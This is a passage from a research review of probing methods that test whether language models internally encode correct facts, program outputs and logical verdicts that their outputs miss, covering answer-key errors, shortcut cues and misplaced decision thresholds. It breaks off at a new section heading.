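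The probe could also have succeeded by recognizing a neatly written name, because in these cases the correct answer came from a database and all the wrong ones came from the model. Its training might have encouraged this, since the correct training answers matched the database exactly and the wrong ones came from a sampling setting that produces more unusual text. As one check, the researchers trained classifiers on the words alone, or on the model's initial representation of each token, and tested them on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. These classifiers scored 49% to 51%, compared with 64% for the probe, so a simple difference in style is unlikely to explain the result.

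Gekhman and colleagues call their 40% gap a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge. But a better external method would make the gap smaller, and they tried only three, without optimizing the prompts. The 40% is therefore the gap between one probe and the best of three external methods, while the definition requires a comparison with every external method.

Choosing whichever of the 1,000 samples the probe scored highest raised average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, even though the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions. When the researchers added the listed answer wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

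### Why a model might not write a fact it encodes

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for an explanation in the first token of the answer. They tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about people, books and other subjects. In many of the failures, the correct first token could be decoded from the middle layers, where it scored higher than the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question, but by the final layer another token scored higher. Common tokens start with an advantage, and the evidence for a rarer correct token may be too weak to overcome it.

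The researchers then edited the final activations to give the correct token as much support as it has in a typical successful answer. In most of the models, this made that token the top choice in more than half of the failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong, so a decodable first token is weak evidence that the model knows the whole fact. Which facts counted as decodable also depended on the decoding method.

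Some software normalizes final-layer activations, meaning it rescales them to a standard range, before returning them. In an earlier version of this work, Ruscio and Thompson normalized these activations a second time, an error other researchers could easily repeat. Predictions reconstructed from the activations matched the model's actual top choice only 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. This check is worth running before training any probe on recorded activations.

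### Errors in the answer key

A program can mark sums perfectly, but facts are harder to mark because one fact has many correct wordings. In the Inside-Out study, exact matching against the database would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. The study's language-model judge found far more and agreed with human markers on at least 99.7% of answers. That agreement figure is misleading, however, because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. On the manufacturer questions, about 9% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong.

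The number of correct answers the judge rejected is harder to estimate. The researchers checked 540 rejected answers and found no mistakes, but a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty if the true error rate were 0.55%. The judge rejected 311,324 answers to the spouse questions alone. At that error rate, about 1,700 of them would be correct, compared with about 3,400 answers that it correctly accepted. A few such errors hardly affect *K*, but a single one can change whether a model counts as knowing a fact perfectly.

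Aijaz and colleagues had similar trouble with names. In a pilot test, they marked a model's English answers against a key written in Arabic and counted 6 of 200 facts as known. The count rose to 30 after they added alternative names to the key. Even in the final version, their marking was wrong for 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, mostly because it rejected correct ones.

A fact can also have several correct answers or change over time, as when people remarry or musicians change labels. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions for which the database listed more than one answer, but this doesn't help if the database is incomplete. Their answer key also dates from 2021. If a singer changed label in 2022 and a newer model has learned this, the model's up-to-date answer is marked wrong, and so is a probe that correctly reads the model's belief. Questions about authors and manufacturers are safer because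 the answers rarely change.

### Plausible false statements

Many tests of truth probes use ready-made statements instead of a model's own answers. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on activations to separate true statements from false ones on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced their result. With the best layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe averaged 83% accuracy on topics not in its training data.

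However, the false statements came from a program that put random values into templates, and some were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, or a higher one. The probe's accuracy on the same layer fell to 74%. A probe trained on the new statements reached 77%.

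They then tested statements the model had written itself. They asked it each trivia question ten times, kept the questions it got right about half the time, and had another language model mark the answers. Averaged over question sources, the probe's accuracy was now only 56% to 59%, depending on the layer. A second model, OPT-6.7b, gave similar results.

The fall from 83% to between 74% and 77% is fairly clear evidence that implausible false statements had made the original test too easy. The further fall to below 60% is harder to interpret because the format and topics had changed too. The selection also favoured questions on which the model's knowledge was shaky, and even a perfect probe can detect little when a model has no settled belief about the answer.

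### Recall and truth

Some false answers come from associations a model has learned. Barack Obama worked in Chicago for years but was born in Honolulu. A model that has often seen "Obama" and "Chicago" together may say he was born in Chicago, using the same association that would give a correct answer to a question about his career. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true.

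To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete factual sentences. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classified a wrong answer as an *associated* error if blocking changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. All other errors were *unassociated*, such as naming a random city as the birthplace of someone the model has memorised nothing about. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

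The table shows how well three methods separated correct answers from each type of error, measured by AUROC:

| Method | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

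Page views detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probe did, even though they contain no information about the model's internal states. Llama answered correctly for 52% of the most popular subjects and 5% of the least popular, so a probe that has only learned to recognize famous names can appear to detect truth. On associated errors, page views were useless and the probe was only moderately better than guessing.

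Training the models to refuse questions produced a similar contrast. After being trained on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones.

Part of the difference comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They put an error in the associated group when the model relied on the subject at least as much as in a typical correct answer, so the definition itself required some resemblance to correct recall. But they found the same resemblance in measurements they did not use for sorting, such as the strength of the model's representation of the subject. Their conclusion also fits two later results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage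 points over features of the prompt. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports AUROC gains of 0.002 and 0.004 over output-based methods for two models on one factual task, though the gains on multiple-choice questions were 0.029 and 0.060.

This seems to conflict with the Inside-Out study, but the two studies test different abilities. Cheang and colleagues tested whether a probe can tell, across many questions, which of the model's answers are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether it can rank the candidates for a single question, so recognizing a famous subject gives it no advantage. Some of their wrong candidates, such as BMW for the B58, also have a real association with the subject. A stricter test would combine the two designs by using only wrong candidates that are associated with the subject. For Obama's birthplace, these would include Chicago but not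 Portland, and a probe that measures only the strength of an association would have no basis for ranking Honolulu higher.

### Finding out what a model knows

As with sums, the simplest way to establish that a model knows a fact is to ask it the same question repeatedly. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labels a question "known" if all of a model's sampled answers are correct and "unknown" if all are wrong. Aijaz and colleagues sampled eight answers and used three categories, with "known" for at least 75% correct, "weak" for at least 25% and "unknown" for anything less. When they sampled again, 98.9% of the unknown facts kept their label but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. A test of hidden knowledge should therefore leave out the weak facts.

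Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show that it knows the answer, but a model that never answers correctly may still know it. Aijaz and colleagues argue that this was rare among the facts they classed as unknown. For 91% to 98% of these facts, none of the eight samples contained the correct answer. A linear probe also separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 before the model had written anything.

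Neither argument rules out hidden knowledge. The probe received activations from the question alone, so it could predict that the model was unlikely to produce the answer, but not whether the model would recognize the answer if shown it. Gekhman and colleagues tested recognition. For 56% of their questions, 1,000 samples produced no correct answer. Their probe still ranked the listed answer first in about a sixth of these cases, or 9% of all questions. A model may well lack most of the facts it never states, while a minority are present but hard to elicit.

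Sampling also can't detect facts that a model always withholds, whether deliberately or because of censorship, because its answers look the same as those of a model that never learned them. Answers like "I don't know" are poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. Llama-3.1-8B gave such answers for 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic but only 5.0% in English.

Researchers should also vary the question, because a fact that a model recalls across several rewordings is a much better basis for a test than one correct answer. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, changing the wording, format, context or language. One model correctly named Nickelodeon as the network behind the television series *Zoey 101*, then switched to MTV when the language changed. Among the items that Qwen2.5-7B first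 answered correctly, those with more stable internal representations stayed correct 83.8% of the time under new conditions, compared with 66.3% for the less stable ones.

A more controlled option is to invent facts and fine-tune a model on them. Suppose researchers teach one copy of a model that a company called Ostrel makes the Varnholt 6 bus, and teach another copy that Kelmar makes it. Neither the bus nor the companies exist, so the model can't have learned about them earlier, and the answer key can't be out of date. Both copies receive the same question and candidate answers, but the correct answer is different for each. No cue in the wording can give the right answer for both copies, so a probe that succeeds on both must be using what each copy learned. As a further check, researchers can run the probe on the original model, which learned neither fact, and should find no preference for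 either company.

The researchers would still have to confirm that each copy can answer reworded questions and hasn't just memorized a sentence. Fine-tuning can also change more than they intended. Aijaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on unknown facts led models to make up answers to other questions. And a fact learned from a few hundred training examples may leave a different trace from one that appeared in many contexts during the original training. A probe that works on invented facts therefore also needs testing on real facts that the model reliably recalls.

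## Code execution: answers checked by running the program

A factual answer key can go out of date or omit a correct wording, but researchers can get the answer key for a program by running it. A deterministic program does the same thing every time it receives the same input, so the interpreter, the software that executes it, can label any number of test items without a human marker. Unlike a calculator, an interpreter can also record the intermediate steps in an *execution trace*, which lists the value of every variable after each line. Researchers can use the trace to test whether a model tracks a calculation midway as well as whether it reaches the right result.

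### A five-line program

| Line | Code | *a* afterwards | *b* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a = 7` | 7 | – |
| 2 | `b = a - 3` | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | `a = a + b` | 11 | 4 |
| 4 | `if a > 9: b = a - 9` | 11 | 2 |
| 5 | `print(b)` | 11 | 2 |

The trace shows that the program prints 2, that *a* is 11 after line 3, and that the assignment in line 4 runs. A good foil for the output is 4, the value of *b* before line 4. The program would also print 4 if line 3 had left *a* at 7, because 7 is not above 9. Both numbers are even single digits and neither appears in the code, so a probe can't distinguish them by size, parity or a match with the prompt. Asking for the value of *a* after line 3 also helps to locate errors. If a probe finds 11 there but ranks 4 above 2 at the end, the model probably went wrong at the condition.

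Some benchmarks already include questions about intermediate steps. REval, which *CodeReasoner* (2025) describes, covers whether a given line will run, what value a variable has after it, and which line runs next. For *CoRE* (2026), language models wrote such questions from Python traces and human experts checked them.

Traces are less useful as labels for much real software. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that programs may depend on random numbers, the state of the machine or replies from outside services, none of which the model can see. A trace then records one of many possible runs, and a model that predicts a different one hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

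### Three tasks with different labels

Research on "code" covers three tasks, whose labels mean different things.

| Task | Example | What the label establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an output | What does the program above print? | the result for this input | whether the program does what its author wanted |
| Judging a program | Does this function meet its specification? | whether it passes the available tests | how it behaves on other inputs |
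| Writing a program | Write a function that meets this specification. | whether the model's attempt passes | whether the model can recognise its own mistakes |

Passing tests does not prove that a program is correct. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from 0. One model's attempt added up the odd numbers at odd positions instead. For the list [5, 5] the right and wrong functions both return 5, and for [2, 4] both return 0, so the wrong function would pass a test suite with only these lists. The list [5, 7] exposes the error. A failed test does prove that a program is wrong, as long as the test itself is right, so "incorrect" is a more reliable label than "correct".

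Getting better at predicting a program's output does not necessarily make a model better at fixing bugs. Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is a language model trained partly on execution traces. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) summarizes an experiment with a smaller version, in which adding Python traces to the training data raised accuracy at predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. The success rate at fixing bugs in real software barely changed, from 18.6% without the traces to 18.4% with them.

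### How well models predict outputs

The usual benchmark for predicting program outputs is *CRUXEval* (2024). According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a language model generated the benchmark's 800 Python functions and their inputs, and the researchers then removed functions with complex arithmetic or many steps. When *CRUXEval* was released, the best open models predicted 44% of the outputs. *CWM* (2025) reported 94% when its model reasoned in words and 88% when it wrote out a full trace, but only about 67% when it had to answer directly.

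Direct answers are more useful than written traces for testing hidden knowledge, because anyone can read a value such as "a = 11" in a trace without a probe. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes models that predict a program's next state after a debugger command, such as stepping into a function. Researchers could compare the values such a model writes with those a probe recovers.

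Direct prediction is still hard on longer programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, mostly on solutions to programming contests. With extended reasoning, it predicted 93.0% of outputs for shorter runs, 77.0% for longer ones and 65.5% of the sets of values midway through a loop. With minimal reasoning, these figures fell to 46.2%, 32.9% and 7.8%. The loop questions required several values at once, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others. Even so, shorter runs look more promising for a probe, because a model that almost never gets the loop values right may never have computed them.

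The type of data also matters, because a test of program state is easier to interpret with numbers than with text. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that text strings made up 46% of CWM's outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of its wrong predictions. Rahmani then tested chains of string functions that CWM could apply individually with 95.3% accuracy. If errors were independent, CWM would get about 79% of five-function chains right, but it got only 25% right. It made no errors on five-function chains for numbers, lists and other non-string types, though Rahmani tested only ten chains of each type. Rahmani attributes the string errors to tokenization. For example, the characters "-." form a single token on their own, but that token is absent when they occur in "a-.-.b".

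### Program state inside a model

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a model learns to track states that its training text never shows. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 random programs for steering a robot around a grid. Each program had six to ten commands, such as "move" and "turn left", and no loops or branches. In the training text, each program followed five pairs of grids, which showed the grid before and after the run but none of the steps in between. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

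While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard executed the commands written so far and trained probes to predict, from the model's activations, the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle lay ahead. But if the activations held only a list of commands, a flexible probe could learn to execute them itself. To check this, they kept the same activations and changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They then worked out the new states and trained new probes to predict them. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes would do as well as the original ones.

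| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The lower scores under the new meanings suggest that the model represents the robot's real state. But the two-layer network reached 76.1% even for meanings the model had never learned, so its 82.3% score would be poor evidence without this control.

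*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that linear probes at the end of each line recovered only 30.87% of variable values, and recovered all the values together in 8.90% of cases, although the model performed well. Interventions on its activations showed specific information moving through the network. A model may therefore retrieve a value when it is needed, without keeping a full table of variables at every line, so a probe's failure to find *a* after line 3 doesn't show that the model has lost it.

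Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, looked for correct answers inside a model when its output was wrong. They generated 24,300 short Python programs with random variable names and single-digit answers. At each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they tried to read the answer with a linear probe. They also moved the activations into a prompt without the program and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. Where both methods succeeded, the probe found the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the remaining layers could use it.

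In some cases both methods found the right answer at the same layer, but the final output was wrong. The share of such cases rose from 25.4% for programs with two arithmetic steps to 47.5% for those with four. Requiring only one matching layer is lenient because each layer is another chance to match one of ten digits, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row. They also reinserted the activations from the successful layer later in the network, which corrected an average of 47.8% of these errors. This suggests that later processing had overwritten a usable answer. The procedure can't recover an unknown answer, though, because they needed the answer key to choose the layer.

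### Probes for correct code

Other researchers use probes to predict whether a whole program is correct. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) had four open models write programs for two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains contest problems, while BigCodeBench contains tasks that require libraries for purposes such as networking and cryptography. Klassert used the benchmarks' tests to label each program correct or incorrect, and trained and tested the probes on different problems. The best single-token probes reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, depending on the model, and 0.64 to 0.73 on BigCodeBench with short instructions.

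Klassert also tested transfer, meaning the performance of a probe trained on one benchmark and tested on the other. These are averages over the four models, using the best choice of token for each:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC after transfer | AUROC when trained on the test benchmark | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 0.611 | 0.677 | 0.066 |
| BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 0.769 | 0.877 | 0.108 |

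Transfer from BigCodeBench, the harder benchmark, to LiveCodeBench gave higher scores than the reverse and preserved more of the advantage over guessing (about 71%, compared with 63%), but the absolute loss was also larger. Which direction works better therefore depends on the measure, and the high scores on LiveCodeBench partly reflect how easy its programs are to probe.

Within BigCodeBench, Klassert left each of seven programming areas out of training in turn and tested on that area. The average change in AUROC ranged from −0.020 to +0.022 across models. This is encouraging, although the probes were not very accurate to begin with.

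As with factual questions, a probe can raise an AUROC across different problems just by recognizing the hard ones. Most of the signal is present before the model writes any code. On LiveCodeBench, Klassert's probes averaged 0.81 at the first token of the response and 0.88 at the last token of code. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used only the prompt's activations to predict whether Qwen3-4B's program would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and removing its linear effect from the activations left 0.842.

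The same problem affects probes on coding agents, which edit and test software over many steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used probes to predict whether the current code passed its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. Probes also predicted later test results better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead. Training on shuffled labels gave 0.50, so the probes were not just fitting noise, but they could still be detecting how difficult the task was. The typical agent also made only two edits in about 50 steps, so the code 25 steps later will often be unchanged.

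A stricter test compares several programs for the same problem. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) derived a direction from pairs of correct and incorrect programs. Ranking programs by this direction worked better than ranking them by the model's output probabilities or stated confidence. The best accuracy at choosing the correct program from four candidates was 41% to 63%, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing.

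The programs in those pairs also differed in style and variable names. In the 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues therefore created each wrong program by making one small edit to a correct one, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`. On BigCodeBench, the new direction separated edited programs from correct ones with high accuracy, but that accuracy did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidates. A probe can evidently learn to detect artificial bugs without learning to recognize correct code in general.

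### Shortcuts particular to code

Code contains cues that let a model or a probe guess the answer without following the program. For example, the name `count_vowels` reveals what the function does. Random variable names, like those Chen and colleagues used, remove this cue. Misleading names make a stricter test. If a function called `largest` returns the smallest number in a list, the correct output differs from the one its name suggests.

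Familiar library functions are another shortcut, because a model may know what `sorted` returns for a common kind of list without tracking intermediate values. Programs assembled at random from basic operations avoid this and are unlikely to appear in the training data. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen its functions and answers. Researchers can also reuse old programs with new inputs, as *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* did with contest solutions.

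Output length can also reveal the label. A model has more chances to make a mistake in a long output, so a probe that appears to detect mistakes may only detect length. Single-digit answers prevent this, as do foils with the same number of tokens as the correct output. Random programs also often return trivial values such as an empty list or "False", so the researcher needs to balance the answers.

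Changing a language's rules can test either the model or the probe. A prompt that tells GPT-4 to count list positions from 1 tests whether the model can follow unfamiliar rules. Jin and Rinard changed only the probe's labels, not the model's input, which tests how much of the computation the probe does itself.

### Wrong outputs and withheld answers

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of hidden knowledge in code. Six models had to follow a variable's value through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as picking at random from the values present would have. But the right value was often the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the model's output scores. A probe can therefore find the right answer in many cases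 where the model gets it wrong without revealing more than the output scores do, as in the logic task on which a model always answered YES.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's results on standard programming exercises were weaker. For four models, the probe was about as accurate as choosing at random among the values present. On CRUXEval, each model made only 7 to 12 errors, which was too few to draw a conclusion and well short of the 40 or more the researchers had planned for. The CRUXEval activations also revealed the input, which was visible in the prompt, much more clearly than the computed output.

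There is therefore little direct evidence on withheld answers in this domain. The models in these experiments made errors, but showed no sign of having settled on the right output and then reported another. A direct test with the five-line program would need a model that reliably answers 2 under normal conditions and a condition that makes it answer 4.

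## Synthetic logic: answers fixed by construction

The premises of a logic puzzle contain everything needed to judge its conclusion. If every lempus is a tumpus and Max is a lempus, then Max is a tumpus, even though both nouns are made up. No stored fact helps with such a question, and its answer can't go out of date. Unlike most code, a puzzle needs no meaningful names or familiar library functions from which a model could guess the answer. The same argument can be rewritten to be about the weather or bank loans, so researchers can test whether a probe responds to the argument or to its subject.

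A program can work out the label by checking every possibility. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this for a set of questions called Horizon Logic. In one question, the facts are that the engine doesn't start and it isn't raining. The rules are that if the engine starts, it is raining, and if the valve isn't closed, it is raining. The task is to determine whether the valve is closed. There are eight combinations of true and false for the three statements "the engine starts", "it is raining" and "the valve is closed". The facts rule out all but two, one with the valve closed and one with it open. The second rule excludes the open valve, because that would mean rain. Only the combination with the valve closed remains, so the label is "True". If combinations with the valve closed and with it open had both remained, the label would have been "Unknown".

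### Thirty arguments in twenty subjects

Villuri and colleagues took their arguments from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, who had GPT-5 write 30 argument structures in symbols and then reword each one for 20 subjects. The structures have 8 to 16 steps. This is one of them, reduced to its premises and conclusion:

| Structure | Weather | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | If moisture converges over the city, thunderclouds develop. | If the firm's interest coverage is above 3, it can pay its interest. |
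| B → C | If thunderclouds develop, heavy rain falls. | If the firm can pay its interest, the bank will approve a loan. |
| ∀x (H(x) → J(x)) | Wherever a cold front passes, temperatures drop. | Every US Treasury bond is acceptable as collateral. |
| H(a) | A cold front is passing the airport. | Bond A is a US Treasury bond. |
| A | Moisture is converging over the city. | The firm's interest coverage is above 3. |
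| **Conclusion: C ∧ J(a)** | Heavy rain falls and temperatures drop at the airport. | The bank will approve a loan and Bond A is acceptable as collateral. |

The 30 structures and 20 subjects combine into 600 arguments. Each argument has one valid conclusion and one foil, so there are 1,200 candidates. The models had to judge each candidate with a single word, YES or NO.

A language model wrote these 600 foils by making a single edit to each valid conclusion. Villuri and colleagues then produced another 503 foils with fixed rules, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing a language model's style. The examples in this table are simplified:

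| Edit | Valid conclusion → foil | Made by | Number | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity flip | Heavy rain falls → Heavy rain does not fall | model | 527 | 0.985 |
| Negation | Temperatures drop → Temperatures do not drop | rule | 329 | 0.994 |
| "Some" to "all" | Some pumps leak → All pumps leak | rule | 106 | 0.975 |
| Role swap | The nurse calls the doctor → The doctor calls the nurse | rule | 46 | 0.917 |
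| Conjunct swap | The app builds and the module passes → The module builds and the app passes | model | 27 | 0.864 |
| Entity swap | Temperatures drop at the airport → Temperatures drop in the city | both | 68 | 0.76–0.81 |

Polarity flips made up 88% of the foils in the main test, so its overall scores mostly measure how well a method detects that one kind of edit.

Foils can also fail in two ways. "Heavy rain does not fall" contradicts the premises, whereas "temperatures drop in the city" could be true but doesn't follow from them. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) separates the task of judging whether a conclusion must be true if the premises are from the task of judging whether all the statements could be true together. A probe that detects only contradictions would catch the flips and miss the entity swaps. The scores in the table partly fit this pattern. "All pumps leak"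 needn't contradict the premises either, but the word "all" may have made those foils easy to detect.

For each test, Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. A probe tested on the finance version of an argument had therefore never been trained on the weather version. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, and it was layer 18 all 30 times. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 on every structure.

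The labels are slightly less reliable than Kirin's because GPT-5 wrote both the structures and the sentences, although Villuri and colleagues describe the labels as exact by construction. Running a proof checker over the 30 structures would be an easy safeguard.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200 candidates and all 503 extra foils. Reversing the order of the two options changed nothing. When the researchers negated the question, which reversed every correct answer, the model answered NO 40 times and its accuracy fell to 38%. Of those NO answers, 32 were for foils, where NO was now wrong, so the output was at least somewhat sensitive to validity.

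The probe had an AUROC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of the candidates correctly. The output margin's AUROC was 0.887, but the margins lay far above zero, the threshold between NO and YES. Their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures at a time and tested it on the remaining one. The new threshold was about 2.93, so a margin of 2.5, for example, now counted as NO instead of YES. The change raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half of the candidates were valid.

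Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, for much the same reason. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mostly corrected the model's preference for YES, without making it much better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than moving the threshold could achieve, so the written steps probably added some computation.

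The researchers also tested five models with different question wordings, answer words and answer orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Arbitrary letters could reverse the ranking of answers, which changing the threshold can't correct. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" that it didn't, one order of the options led the 4-billion-parameter model's margin to rank almost every foil above almost every valid conclusion (AUROC 0.03).

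A model that always agrees might seem to have learned this from training that rewards pleasing answers. However, the version of Qwen3-0.6B from before that training already had margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero. In the larger models the problem had largely disappeared:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
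| Accuracy, higher-scoring of YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's free responses were less accurate because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Its probe outperformed the margin by only 0.008 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.019). The probe on the 4-billion-parameter model was somewhat more useful. It gave the right verdict on 52 of the model's 82 errors but was wrong on about 30 candidates the model had judged correctly.

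### Three explanations for an uninformative answer

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance:

| Explanation | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | high | high | moving the threshold |
| Concealment | about 0.5 | high | reading the internal states |
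| Absence of knowledge | low | about as low as the margin's | no method of reading the answer |

"Concealment" here means that the verdict is present in the activations and missing from the output scores. It doesn't imply that the model is trying to hide anything. On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B's problem was mostly a misplaced threshold, and concealment accounted for at most the remaining 0.076. "Absence" depends on the method. These probes were linear and read one layer at one token, so they could miss knowledge stored in another form.

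In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report what looks like a much clearer case of concealment. They gave eight models 80 questions about cause and effect whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe, trained only on questions that agree with common sense, found the answer the premises supported at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own Yes or No answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the output falls back on common sense.

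A model that always followed common sense would get all 80 questions wrong. Accuracy near 50% could come from a preference for one answer word. "Yes" was correct for 47.5% of the questions, which was exactly the DeepSeek model's accuracy. Such a preference can't explain the lowest score, 35.0%. Accuracy alone can't distinguish concealment from a misplaced threshold, so researchers also need the AUROC of the output margin on the same questions.

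### What a probe can tell without the premises

The logic task has a serious leak. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the model's activations for the candidate conclusion alone. Without the premises, it is impossible to tell whether a conclusion follows, so this probe should have had an AUROC of 0.5. It reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a probe with the premises. When the model was given the premises of a different argument, the AUROC was 0.828.

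Negations caused much of this leak. On them, the probe without premises reached an AUROC of 0.933. Most valid conclusions in such arguments are probably affirmative, so a "not" is enough to mark a candidate as a likely foil. On role swaps, where the foil is an ordinary sentence with the same words, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. This difference of 0.32, though based on only 46 foils, is the best evidence that the model's activations reflect the relation between premises and conclusion.

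Researchers could keep surface wording from revealing the label by making every candidate valid under one set of premises and invalid under another. Suppose the first set contains the premises that thunderclouds bring rain and a north wind brings hail, while the second contains the premises that thunderclouds bring hail and a north wind brings rain. Both sets also include the premise that there are thunderclouds. "Rain falls" follows only from the first set, and "hail falls" only from the second. Each candidate is valid once and invalid once, and the two sets contain the same words, so neither the candidate nor its word overlap with the premises predicts the label.

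### The grid walk

Villuri and colleagues prevented the leak differently in the task where an ant walks on a grid. A path might begin "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the candidate gives the ant's final position as a pair of coordinates. The researchers made false candidates by swapping the final positions of paths with the same number of steps, so every false candidate was the correct answer for another path. True and false candidates had the same distribution of coordinates, and a probe that received only the candidate had an AUROC of 0.500.

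Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin and the probe were both close to guessing, which fits the model not knowing the answers. On paths of two or three moves, the probe beat the margin by 0.118, a larger gap than on the logic task. This is the closest the study comes to concealment, although the probe's AUROC was only 0.704. The main problem for a 1.7-billion-parameter model was instead a misplaced threshold. On short paths, its margin AUROC was 0.799, and fitting a threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

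The 0.500 shows that the candidate alone reveals nothing, but simple comparisons with the path may still help. After "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", the ant is at (−3, 2), which repeats both numbers from the path. A foil such as (1, −1) repeats neither, and it puts the ant to the right of its starting point when the path only went left. These cues are strongest on short paths, where the probe found its signal. Scoring a rule that checks only for repeated numbers and general direction would show how much of the 0.704 requires following the path.

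### When the model writes its own conclusion

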